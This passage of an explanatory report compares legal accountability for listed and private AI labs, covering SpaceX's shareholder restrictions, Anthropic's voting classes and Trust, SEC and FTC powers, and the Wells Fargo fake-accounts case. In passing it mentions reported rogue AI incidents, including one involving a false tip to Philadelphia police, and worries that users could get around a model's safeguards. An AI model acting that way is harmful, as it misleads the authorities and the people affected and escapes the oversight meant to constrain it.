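Texas law also makes directors and officers liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct, acts beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law, so a board that simply never asked about safety would be hard to sue. Renta (2026), in *SpaceX Took Official Step To Go Public*, adds that Texas doesn't let shareholders inspect company records to prepare a lawsuit, the way Marchand did at Blue Bell. In 2025 Delaware narrowed its own inspection right, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes. Marchand's request would probably still have worked under that narrower right, because he needed the minutes.

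### Should investors be free to accept these terms?

Chatman presents the SpaceX listing as a test of whether investors may knowingly make a bad bargain. The law requires companies to disclose their terms but does not require those terms to be fair. SpaceX described its restrictions in the prospectus and warned that they could discourage lawsuits, so investors who disliked them could buy something else or offer a lower price.

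The shares rose 19% on the first day, so buyers don't seem to have demanded much of a discount for the restrictions. Investors may have thought the terms were harmless, or wanted the shares badly enough to ignore them. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the arbitration terms received little attention in the mainstream press.

Chatman also sees the weakness in the argument from consent. Savers in index funds became SpaceX shareholders without choosing to. Large pension funds didn't agree with the terms. In May 2026 the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the California Public Employees' Retirement System wrote to SpaceX to object to its arbitration clause, the barriers to derivative suits and Musk's control, among other things. The pension funds could leave SpaceX out of their active portfolios, but avoiding it in an index fund is harder.

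Investors can also consent only for themselves. A class action may deter a company from misleading the public about a dangerous product, which benefits people who never bought a share and had no part in the agreement between SpaceX and its investors.

### Will the terms survive in court?

Lawyers say investors will certainly challenge the terms, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (2026). Investors could do so on several grounds.

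Both securities acts say that investors can't sign away the protection they give. The Supreme Court has nonetheless enforced arbitration agreements, including ones that ban class actions, so SpaceX has a fairly strong argument for enforcing its restrictions on Rule 10b-5 claims. Its argument is weaker for claims about the IPO, which are the easiest for investors to win. Those claims stay in the Texas court, where the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't protect a ban on class actions. Consumer Finance Monitor says the few courts that have considered such a ban without an arbitration agreement have disagreed with one another.

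Investors could also argue that they never agreed to arbitrate, since someone who buys a share through a phone app doesn't sign the bylaws. SpaceX chose the Texas arbitration statute, which allows the thorough appeals it wanted, but a federal court might instead apply the federal act, which doesn't.

No court appears to have ruled on the shareholder terms yet. A federal appeals court ruled against SpaceX on arbitration in November 2026, but that case concerned eight former employees who say SpaceX fired them for complaining about Musk's social media posts (Law360, *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*).

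If SpaceX succeeds in blocking class actions, thousands of investors might file separate claims, and the lawyers Law360 interviewed thought the company could face an impractical number of arbitrations. SpaceX seems to have anticipated this. If investors file more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait. But the result of the first case doesn't bind the other investors, so SpaceX can't settle with everyone at once the way a company can in a class action. Some companies may therefore prefer class actions. The D&O Diary adds that an aggressive clause could look bad after a scandal and that insurers may charge for the uncertainty.

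### Anthropic stayed in Delaware

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reports that some investors urged both companies not to follow SpaceX to Texas, because Delaware protects shareholders' access to the courts. Anthropic listed as a Delaware company.

Delaware prohibits its companies from using their charters or bylaws to force disputes about how the company is run into arbitration. Lawyers generally read a 2025 amendment as extending that ban to federal securities claims. Delaware also has no equivalent of the Texas law that lets companies set a 3% threshold for derivative suits. Anthropic therefore couldn't copy SpaceX's main terms without a serious risk that a court would strike them down. Press reports on its filing don't mention any such terms, and journalists who had just written about SpaceX's would probably have noticed them.

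Anthropic thus does not appear to limit lawsuits the way SpaceX does. Delaware companies often use their charters to choose a court, typically the state's Court of Chancery for disputes about directors and a federal court for claims about a prospectus. These clauses restrict where shareholders can sue without stopping them from suing together. A court might decide that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides Delaware's ban on arbitration. OpenAI, also a Delaware company, could test the ban when it lists.

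### Who controls the votes

Shareholders elect directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. A company can keep public investors from using that power by selling them shares with few votes or none. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

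At SpaceX, public investors' shares have one vote each and Musk's Class B shares have ten. A holder of ten-vote shares needs only a little over 9% of a company's shares to outvote everyone else if the others' shares have one vote each. Musk has far more than that and controls about 85% of the votes. His holding includes 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but can keep only if SpaceX meets goals such as a Mars colony of a million people. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he owns 94% of those shares.

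Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors (people without close ties to its management) and an independent committee to set executives' pay. It exempts "controlled companies", where one person or group has more than half the votes for directors, though they still need an independent audit committee. SpaceX is using the exemption. Cape Fear Advisors points out in *The Three Layer Cake* that each part of this arrangement is common among listed companies but the combination is unusual.

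Anthropic divided its shares into five classes, and the public can buy only one of them:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
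| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Class F share lets the founders keep control after they have given away most of their stake. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The founders would still keep their 50.1% of the votes, whereas Musk would lose votes if he gave away his shares. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would briefly give public investors real influence. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

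Anthropic told investors that it too is a controlled company. It warned in its prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote". The company also said its structure could make directors and managers difficult to replace, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) restated its principle of "one share, one vote" in a June letter to SpaceX. It argues that directors answer to all shareholders only when votes match ownership. Ritter's figures don't show that investors in companies with unequal votes have generally lost out. Technology companies that listed with several classes of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That may only be because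 founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control.

Giving shareholders more votes would not obviously be better for people outside the company. Investors who bought at a valuation of $1.5 trillion might well vote against delaying a profitable model for safety reasons. Founders with secure control can delay it anyway, but they can also release it too early, and shareholders could not vote them out for doing so.

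### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's answer to that problem is the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026 the Trust appointed a director, which gave its appointees a majority of the board. By October it had one empty seat and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

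The Trust is powerful on paper, since it can also remove the directors it elects. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together. He also thinks the trustees seem well suited to good governance but less so to AI safety. The Trust's power could grow once enough founders have left and the Class F share disappears.

Experience with this sort of body is discouraging but very limited. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counts only three companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board fought its corporate owner for years. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to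 dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its employees. Anthropic's Trust would have the same weakness in a serious dispute, and staff who own valuable listed shares might be even less willing to support it.

### Who can enforce the public purpose

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

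Under Delaware law, however, directors owe no duty to people merely because they benefit from the company's purpose or suffer from its conduct. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance those people's interests against shareholders' interests. To sue, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach the minimum.

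Listing therefore made Anthropic's purpose much easier to enforce. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the 2% stake needed before listing would be worth $30 billion. The $2 million stake needed after listing was about 24,100 shares at the IPO price, which a small foundation or a few dozen committed investors could afford. Anthropic's listing thus lowered the threshold for this claim by a factor of 15,000, whereas SpaceX's came with a 3% threshold for suing directors.

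Such a suit would be hard to win. The directors satisfy the law if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of sound judgment could have approved. A board that discussed a model's risks before releasing it would almost certainly meet that standard, though courts have had very few chances to say what would violate it. Shareholders are also unlikely to collect damages from directors who had no conflict of interest, so they would mostly be asking a judge to order a change in conduct.

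Public benefit corporation status helps directors defend a cautious decision but puts little pressure on careless boards. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and a shareholder sued over the lost profit, the directors could point to their legal duty to consider more than profit.

Some shareholders may also be able to enforce the agreement that governs the Trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong from before the listing, quotes the company as saying that it could enforce the agreement, as could groups of shareholders that had held a large enough stake for long enough. The quoted passage doesn't specify the required stake or holding period.

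### Shareholder proposals

Under SEC Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years, or $25,000 for one year, can currently put a proposal of up to 500 words to a shareholder vote at the company's expense. Most of these proposals are only requests, and most fail. In 2024, for example, the union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines for it. About 37.5% of the votes supported the request, a high figure for a proposal that management opposed.

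In September 2026 the SEC moved to scrap its rules on shareholder proposals (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). Without the rules, state law and each company's bylaws would decide whether a shareholder could put a request on the ballot. An investor refused by the company could still ask other shareholders directly for their votes, but mailing material to millions of them costs far more than most campaigners can afford. Supporters argue that companies shouldn't have to pay for activists' campaigns on issues that most shareholders vote down.

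The loss would matter even at Anthropic, where the founders can defeat any proposal. The Class F share always has 50.1% of the votes, so anyone can work out how the Class A holders voted. If the founders voted that share against a proposal for more safety testing and the proposal still got 40% of all votes, about four-fifths of the Class A votes would have supported it. The result wouldn't bind the board, but the founders would find it embarrassing to ignore.

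## What regulators can do to a private lab and to a listed one

SpaceX's bylaws restrict its shareholders but don't bind the government. Federal and state agencies can investigate a lab, and most of their powers apply whether or not it is listed.

| Power | Private lab | Listed lab |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud charges over share sales | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on stopping staff from talking to the SEC | Yes | Yes |
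| Consumer-protection law | Yes | Yes |
| Export controls | Yes | Yes |
| Charges over false SEC reports or poor controls | Generally no | Yes |
| Recovery of executives' pay after an accounting error | Generally no | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley protection for staff who report fraud to a manager | Generally no | Yes |

### Lying to private investors

If someone lies to a private company's investors, the SEC can bring a civil case and the Justice Department can bring a criminal one, because the 1934 act's ban on fraud covers private share sales.

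Theranos, a blood-testing startup, raised more than $700 million from private investors by claiming that its small machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. In March 2018 the SEC accused the company, its founder Elizabeth Holmes and its former president Sunny Balwani of fraud. The SEC said Theranos had told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014 but took in little more than $100,000. Holmes settled without admitting the charges, paid $500,000, gave up voting control and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. Because Theranos was private, she could keep running it, and did until prosecutors charged her that June.

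A jury convicted Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts about patients, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Another jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's former president, of defrauding both investors and patients. Prosecutors could pursue the harm to patients, but they had to prove fraud against patients separately from fraud against investors.

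In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, in a similar case about AI. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand. A frontier lab would run the same legal risk if it told investors in a funding round that a model had passed a safety test it had failed.

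The SEC is less likely to notice when a private company lies to investors, because private companies don't file regular reports with it. Theranos's false claims came to light after former employees spoke to health regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Staff who want to talk

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any SEC whistleblower award. These awards are 10% to 30% of the money collected in a case with penalties above $1 million.

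In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements had made employees waive whistleblower awards and get the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already dropped non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case. At the time of the complaint, the largest penalty under the SEC's whistleblower protection rule was the $18 million that JPMorgan's securities arm paid in January 2024. That equals about three hours of OpenAI's revenue at its September 2026 rate.

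Listing adds protection for people who complain inside the company. At a private company, federal securities law protects a whistleblower from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of listed companies and their subsidiaries who report to a manager. An employee who wins can get their job back with lost pay. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024) the Supreme Court made these cases easier to win by ruling that employees must prove that their report contributed to the firing, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

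However, the employee's report has to concern fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect an engineer at a listed lab who tells her manager that a new model is dangerous, but it probably does if she says that the annual report falsely describes the model as safe. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a lawsuit in California state court by an engineer who says he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in Grok. Sarbanes-Oxley wouldn't normally cover warnings like those unless they also concerned what investors had been told. California's SB 53 does protect certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks.

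### Misleading the people who use the product

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a lab without showing that it misled an investor. In testimony to a Senate committee, the FTC (2026) described a broad mandate to protect Americans from "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A lab could breach that standard by telling parents that its chatbot is safe for children when it knows it isn't.

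Whether a company is listed makes little difference to whether the FTC investigates it. The seven recipients of an earlier set of FTC orders included Alphabet, Meta and Snap, which were listed or part of a listed group, and OpenAI and xAI, which were private (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order requiring the company to change its behaviour, and the company faces fines if it breaks the order. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has told senators that the agency is not a general AI regulator and would need Congress to make it one.

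States have their own consumer-protection laws, and many allow fines for a first violation. On 14 October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

### How export controls took two models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline (Fortune, 2026). The White House had worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards, a concern Anthropic had dismissed, according to Semafor.

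Export controls cover software and technical data as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. Weiss Ratings' investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that the June action extended this approach to people using an application remotely, and that the legal basis for doing so was untested. An online service can't easily check every customer's nationality, so a ban on foreign users can amount to a ban on the product. A willful breach of export rules carries up to 20 years in prison, which discourages a company from continuing to sell while the ban's legality is disputed.

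Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. Anthropic, a private company, had been unable to sell its best products for almost three weeks. The SEC has no comparable power over the products of any company, listed or private.

The government also used its power as a customer. In February, President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Nolan recounts. By mid-June, the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune.

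Listing would not have protected Anthropic from any of this, and its plan to list may have made it more vulnerable. It had sent the SEC its draft prospectus less than two weeks before the order, and Semafor pointed out that it is hard to sell shares to the public while a key product is off the market. An agency that can move a company's share price has extra leverage over it. That helps if the agency is right about the danger, but an agency with a weak case or a political grudge has the same leverage.

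### One inquiry, two companies

In autumn 2026 the FTC investigated Anthropic, which was about to list, and OpenAI, which was not, over the same subjects. The inquiry is therefore a fairly good test of what a listing makes public.

The FTC opened the investigation over the summer, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) described it on 30 September as the first major American regulatory action since reports of rogue AI incidents. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and contained requests for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Axios reported the demands the next morning and an FTC spokesperson confirmed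 them, so the public learned of both before either company had to disclose them.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the demand and its subjects: consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Anthropic also told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

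Anthropic could hardly warn investors about regulators in general while leaving out an inquiry already under way, even though a demand for documents isn't a lawsuit and Form S-1 doesn't list it as something a company must always report. Omitting the inquiry would have repeated Alphabet's mistake over Google+, under the stricter liability that applies to a prospectus.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
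| Demand for documents | Yes, 14 October | Yes, 14 October |
| How the public first learned of it | Axios, then the FTC | Axios, then the FTC |
| What the company had to publish | The inquiry, if material, and its possible effects on the business | Nothing |
| Demand for executives' testimony | Yes, confirmed by the FTC on 26 October | Not confirmed |
| Next required public update | First 10-K, due by 31 March 2027, if still material | None until it publishes a prospectus |

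OpenAI may have described the inquiry in its draft prospectus, but the public can't read that document yet. The ban on fraud also applied to whatever the company told investors in its latest private fundraising.

Anthropic's prospectus was not the first public source to reveal the FTC's demand for testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson told Axios about the demand on 26 October, the day the agency sent it and Anthropic published the prospectus. Axios had reported eleven days earlier that the FTC planned to compel top AI executives to testify.

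Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi suggests that the demand for testimony seemed to confirm this. The evidence is weak, because the spokesperson said people at other, unnamed AI companies had received such demands too. OpenAI's executives may have been among them.

So far the prospectus has added fairly little to what the public knew, mainly Anthropic's own view of what the inquiry might cost it. The gap between what the public learns about Anthropic and about OpenAI should grow once reporters lose interest. If the FTC drops its OpenAI inquiry or settles for a small change in practice, OpenAI can leave the announcement to the agency. Anthropic will have to decide before each annual and quarterly report whether its investors need an update. Neither company has to publish the documents it gives the FTC.

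### What the SEC can do once a company lists

The SEC can charge a listed company over a materially false 10-K or 10-Q without proving the intent or recklessness that a Rule 10b-5 case requires. A listed company must also have procedures for getting important information to the people who write its reports.

The SEC has interpreted that second duty broadly. In 2023 Activision Blizzard, a video-game company, paid $35 million to settle charges that it had no adequate procedure for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct and assessing whether investors should hear about them. The settlement also covered a breach of the whistleblower rule. The SEC did not allege that any of Activision's reports were false. By the same reasoning, a listed lab would need a way for its safety team to tell its lawyers about incidents like the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Commissioner Hester Peirce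 dissented in the Activision case, objecting that the SEC's approach had no clear limit because almost any information might matter to investors.

An officer-and-director bar hurts more after a listing, because the company can no longer keep the barred person in charge. Theranos could keep Elizabeth Holmes in charge after she was barred because it was private. Losing the job may deter a founder far more than a fine that the company or its insurers would pay.

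Executives of a listed company can also lose pay. Under exchange rules that took effect in 2023, a company that has to correct its accounts must recover any bonus pay from the previous three years that executives received only because the figures were wrong. Suppose a listed lab pays its chief executive a bonus of 0.1% of revenue. It reports revenue of $60 billion and pays a bonus of $60 million, then finds that it overstated revenue by $5 billion. It must recover $5 million, even if the chief executive had nothing to do with the error.

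Sarbanes-Oxley has a harsher clawback rule for cases where misconduct caused the accounting error. The SEC can demand all the bonuses that the chief executive and finance chief received in the year after the false accounts came out, along with their profits from selling the company's shares. It can do this even if someone else committed the misconduct. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011 although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

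Both recovery rules apply only when a company corrects its accounts. If a lab lied about a model's safety but reported its revenue correctly, its executives could keep their bonuses under either rule.

### Facebook paid and SolarWinds didn't

Two cases help show how far the SEC can go when a company's disclosures concern something other than money.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the SEC $100 million over its handling of the Cambridge Analytica affair. Facebook had discovered in 2015 that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. For more than two years afterwards, it still told investors that someone "may" misuse such data. The SEC also alleged that Facebook had no procedure for telling the people who wrote its reports what its staff knew about misuse. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the charges.

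The SEC's $100 million penalty against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica affair equalled about 16 hours of the company's 2018 revenue. On the same day, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for breaking a 2012 privacy order, partly over the same affair. Consumer-protection law cost Facebook 50 times as much as securities law, and the FTC could have imposed its penalty on a private company. Facebook was exposed to such a large fine because it was already under an order, so a lab with no history of trouble with the FTC would not have been.

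In October 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, over statements they had made before and after Russian hackers got into the company's product. SolarWinds fought the suit, and in July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of it.

The SEC argued that the legal duty to keep "internal accounting controls" covered cybersecurity, because hackers could steal a company's most valuable assets. Judge Engelmayer held that the phrase covered only financial accounting. He also found the company's warnings to investors about hacking adequate and dismissed the claims about its first report on the attack. If other judges agree, the SEC can't use the accounting-controls rule to police how labs protect their models, let alone how the models behave.

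The surviving part of the case concerned a security statement that SolarWinds had published on its website, mainly for customers. The statement described strong passwords and strict limits on who could use the company's systems, but employees' internal messages described serious weaknesses. Engelmayer ruled that the SEC could pursue the statement as fraud because investors could read it too. The SEC dropped the remaining claim in November 2025 and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

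The two cases are compatible. Facebook knew the misuse had happened, whereas SolarWinds had seen separate incidents before the main attack came to light but had not worked out how they were connected. But neither case settles much, because no judge tested the SEC's theory against Facebook, and the SolarWinds ruling came from one district judge and doesn't bind others.

For a listed lab, the surviving SolarWinds claim may be the more important precedent. A system card that says a model refused 99% of dangerous requests is specific and checkable, like a statement about passwords. If the lab's own tests showed 60%, the SEC would have a better case over the system card than over any vague warning in a 10-K. The SEC also sued Brown personally, which may worry the people who write system cards.

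The present SEC may not want to bring such cases. In October 2024 the agency fined four technology companies for playing down how the SolarWinds hack had affected them. Peirce and another commissioner, Mark Uyeda, dissented and accused the agency of second-guessing the companies. Uyeda has since welcomed the SEC's change of direction under Paul Atkins.

### Fewer cases

The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions for the fiscal year ending 30 September 2026, Atkins's first full year as chairman. The most useful column below counts standalone actions, which are new cases. The total also includes follow-on proceedings, which bar people from the industry after another case has ended, and before 2026 it included some other actions.

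| Fiscal year | All actions | Standalone actions | Money ordered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 784 | 501 | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 583 | 431 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | 456 | 303 | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | 348 | 235 | $1.1 billion |

Standalone actions fell by 22% in 2026, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*, and were down 53% from 2023. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Actions Drop to Estimated 308 in Fiscal 2026* (2026) reported an early estimate by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that put the total 57% below the average for 2018 to 2025. The official count was higher, but still only about half that average.

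Dollar totals are a poor guide to the trend because a few very large cases can make up most of a year's total. The 2025 total also included money that the SEC treated as already paid. Civil penalties alone came to $343 million in 2026, about a sixth of the 2024 figure.

The agency says it is choosing better cases. In April the SEC (2026) accused its previous leadership of chasing headlines and rushing out cases before the presidential inauguration in January 2025. It singled out 95 actions since fiscal 2022 against firms that had failed to keep employees' business messages, and 13 cases about registering crypto firms and defining securities dealers. It said these cases had identified no direct harm to investors. It is now concentrating on fraud cases, which can take two years or more to produce results.

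That explains some of the fall but not most of it. The 108 cases the SEC criticised were spread over at least three years, or at most 36 a year on average, while the SEC brought 266 fewer standalone actions in 2026 than in 2023. The SEC's point about time is stronger, since fraud investigations opened in 2025 might not have reached court yet. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency's leaders regard the past year as a starting point and are encouraging staff to open cases that fit their priorities. The law firm warns its clients that lower numbers do not mean lower risk, though it has some interest in saying so because it defends companies against the SEC.

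The SEC also has fewer people. Atkins told Congress in May 2025 that it had about 4,200 employees, down 16% from about 5,000 a year earlier. Standalone actions fell far more, by 45% between 2024 and 2026, so a staff shortage can't be the whole explanation either. The agency says it has since hired lawyers, accountants, technologists and data specialists for its enforcement division. If the SEC is right about the delay, the number of fraud cases should rise in fiscal 2027 or 2028, around the time Anthropic and SpaceX file their second annual reports.

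## The Wells Fargo fake-accounts case, step by step

Wells Fargo was listed on the New York Stock Exchange while its branch staff were opening accounts in customers' names without their permission. The bank filed regular reports with the SEC, an outside auditor approved its financial statements and controls, and it answered to shareholders and several bank regulators. The case therefore helps show what disclosure, auditors, shareholders and regulators do when a listed company harms people who aren't its investors, and how much of that would have happened anyway at a private company.

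### The number investors watched

Cross-selling means selling more products to existing customers. Wells Fargo adopted the idea when it merged with another bank, Norwest, in 1998. Norwest had a programme called "GR-8", after its target of eight products per household. Until 2016 Wells Fargo published a cross-sell ratio, the average number of products held per customer household. The ratio was 6.16 at the end of 2013. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the bank's average of six products per customer was four times the industry's.

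According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2020), Wells Fargo told investors that cross-selling was the foundation of its business and was based on customers' needs. Leaders of the Community Bank, the branch business that earned more than half of Wells Fargo's revenue, set sales goals that they expected only half the regions to meet. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 quarterly bonus, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. But the independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) concluded that employees cheated mainly because their managers pressured them, and many feared for their jobs.

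Some bankers forged customers' signatures, and others entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't reach customers for its satisfaction surveys. A new account often counted towards a goal only if it had money in it, so bankers moved money into it from the customer's other accounts, which was known as simulated funding. One branch manager's husband, daughters, brother and father had 81 accounts between them.

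Publishing the ratio seems to have made the pressure worse. In October 2012 the Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, asked why its leaders were preparing a sales plan that everyone knew was unattainable. The head of deposit products replied that they were "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". That is one executive's opinion, and a private bank could have set the same goals, but it wouldn't have had analysts asking why the ratio had stopped rising.

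### Warnings from 2002 onwards

In 2002 Wells Fargo fired a group of employees at a branch in Fort Collins, Colorado, for faking sales, and set up a task force on the problem. In August 2004 a manager in the bank's investigations unit reported that such cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and dismissals from 21 to 223. Staff felt they couldn't meet their goals without cheating. The manager noted that two other banks had cut such dismissals by changing their incentives, and recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or dropping its sales goals.

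The manager's report went to the chief auditor and an in-house lawyer, among others. That December, the task force wrote to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the regional branches, but left out the manager's findings. An internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague" that year, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Tolstedt took charge of the whole Community Bank in 2007. The bank did not drop its sales goals until October 2016.

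The bank's own figures got worse for years before they improved. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to a peak of 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. The share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. As the bank eased its goals slightly and paid more attention to the problem, allegations fell to 958 a quarter by early 2016, and the share of new accounts with money put into them rose above 95%.

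By late 2013, the bank was firing about 1,000 people a year for sales misconduct, or 1% of the Community Bank's staff. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took the figure as good news because he thought it meant that 99% were behaving properly. But the figure included only the people the bank had caught, and it was catching another 1% every year.

Russ Anderson still defends the bank's record, pointing out in American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* that 5,300 dismissals over five years, at a bank with 6,000 branches, is less than one per branch per year. Her arithmetic is right, but the number of dismissals also depended on how hard the bank looked for misconduct, and executives had taken steps that reduced the number of employees it flagged.

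The bank's internal auditors rated its controls on sales misconduct "Effective" in April 2011 and again in December 2013. They checked whether the bank investigated allegations and fired the people responsible, which it did. When they reviewed the bonus plans in 2012, they relied mainly on the plan documents and did not interview bankers about how the plans worked in practice.

### A journalist, then a city

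On 2 October 2013, an editor at the Los Angeles Times asked a reporter, Scott Reckard, to follow up a tip from a recently fired Wells Fargo employee, according to American Banker. Reckard's article, *Wells Fargo's pressure-cooker sales culture comes at a cost* (2013), began with the cross-selling that the bank boasted about in its earnings reports. The bank's disclosures gave him a starting point, but for the story itself he relied on internal documents and interviews with about three dozen current and former employees (Los Angeles Times, *Times investigation of Wells Fargo culture provokes strong reaction*, 2013).

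The board's risk reports first listed sales practices as a significant risk in February 2014, two months after the article. A year later, managers lowered the risk rating from high to medium because they thought the problem was under control.

On 4 May 2015 the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank over the practices the newspaper had reported (WVTF, *LA Lawsuit Alleges Wells Fargo Engaged In Fraudulent Conduct*, 2015). Directors asked how many employees the bank had dismissed. At a meeting on 19 May, managers told them of 230 dismissals from one investigation. The bank's investigators had counted 1,229 departures over sales misconduct in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

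A draft of the presentation had included the 1% figure, but someone deleted it during a call between Community Bank managers and lawyers. Everyone on the call who later gave an interview said they couldn't remember why. The directors concluded from emails that Russ Anderson had probably argued for the deletion, with Tolstedt's support.

The bank's main regulator was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), whose examiners work inside the largest national banks. The OCC was slow too. In a 2017 review of its own work, it found that its examiners had known by January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about faked sales. They had raised the matter with Tolstedt but not followed it up properly. During examinations in February and May 2015, bank staff gave examiners information that played down the problem. Russ Anderson told American Banker that the OCC had paid little attention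 to sales misconduct until the city sued. The OCC accused her of misleading its examiners, so she has an interest in saying this, but the 2017 review broadly supports her on this point.

### Three days' profit

Wells Fargo settled for $185 million on 8 September 2016, paying $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and $50 million to Los Angeles.

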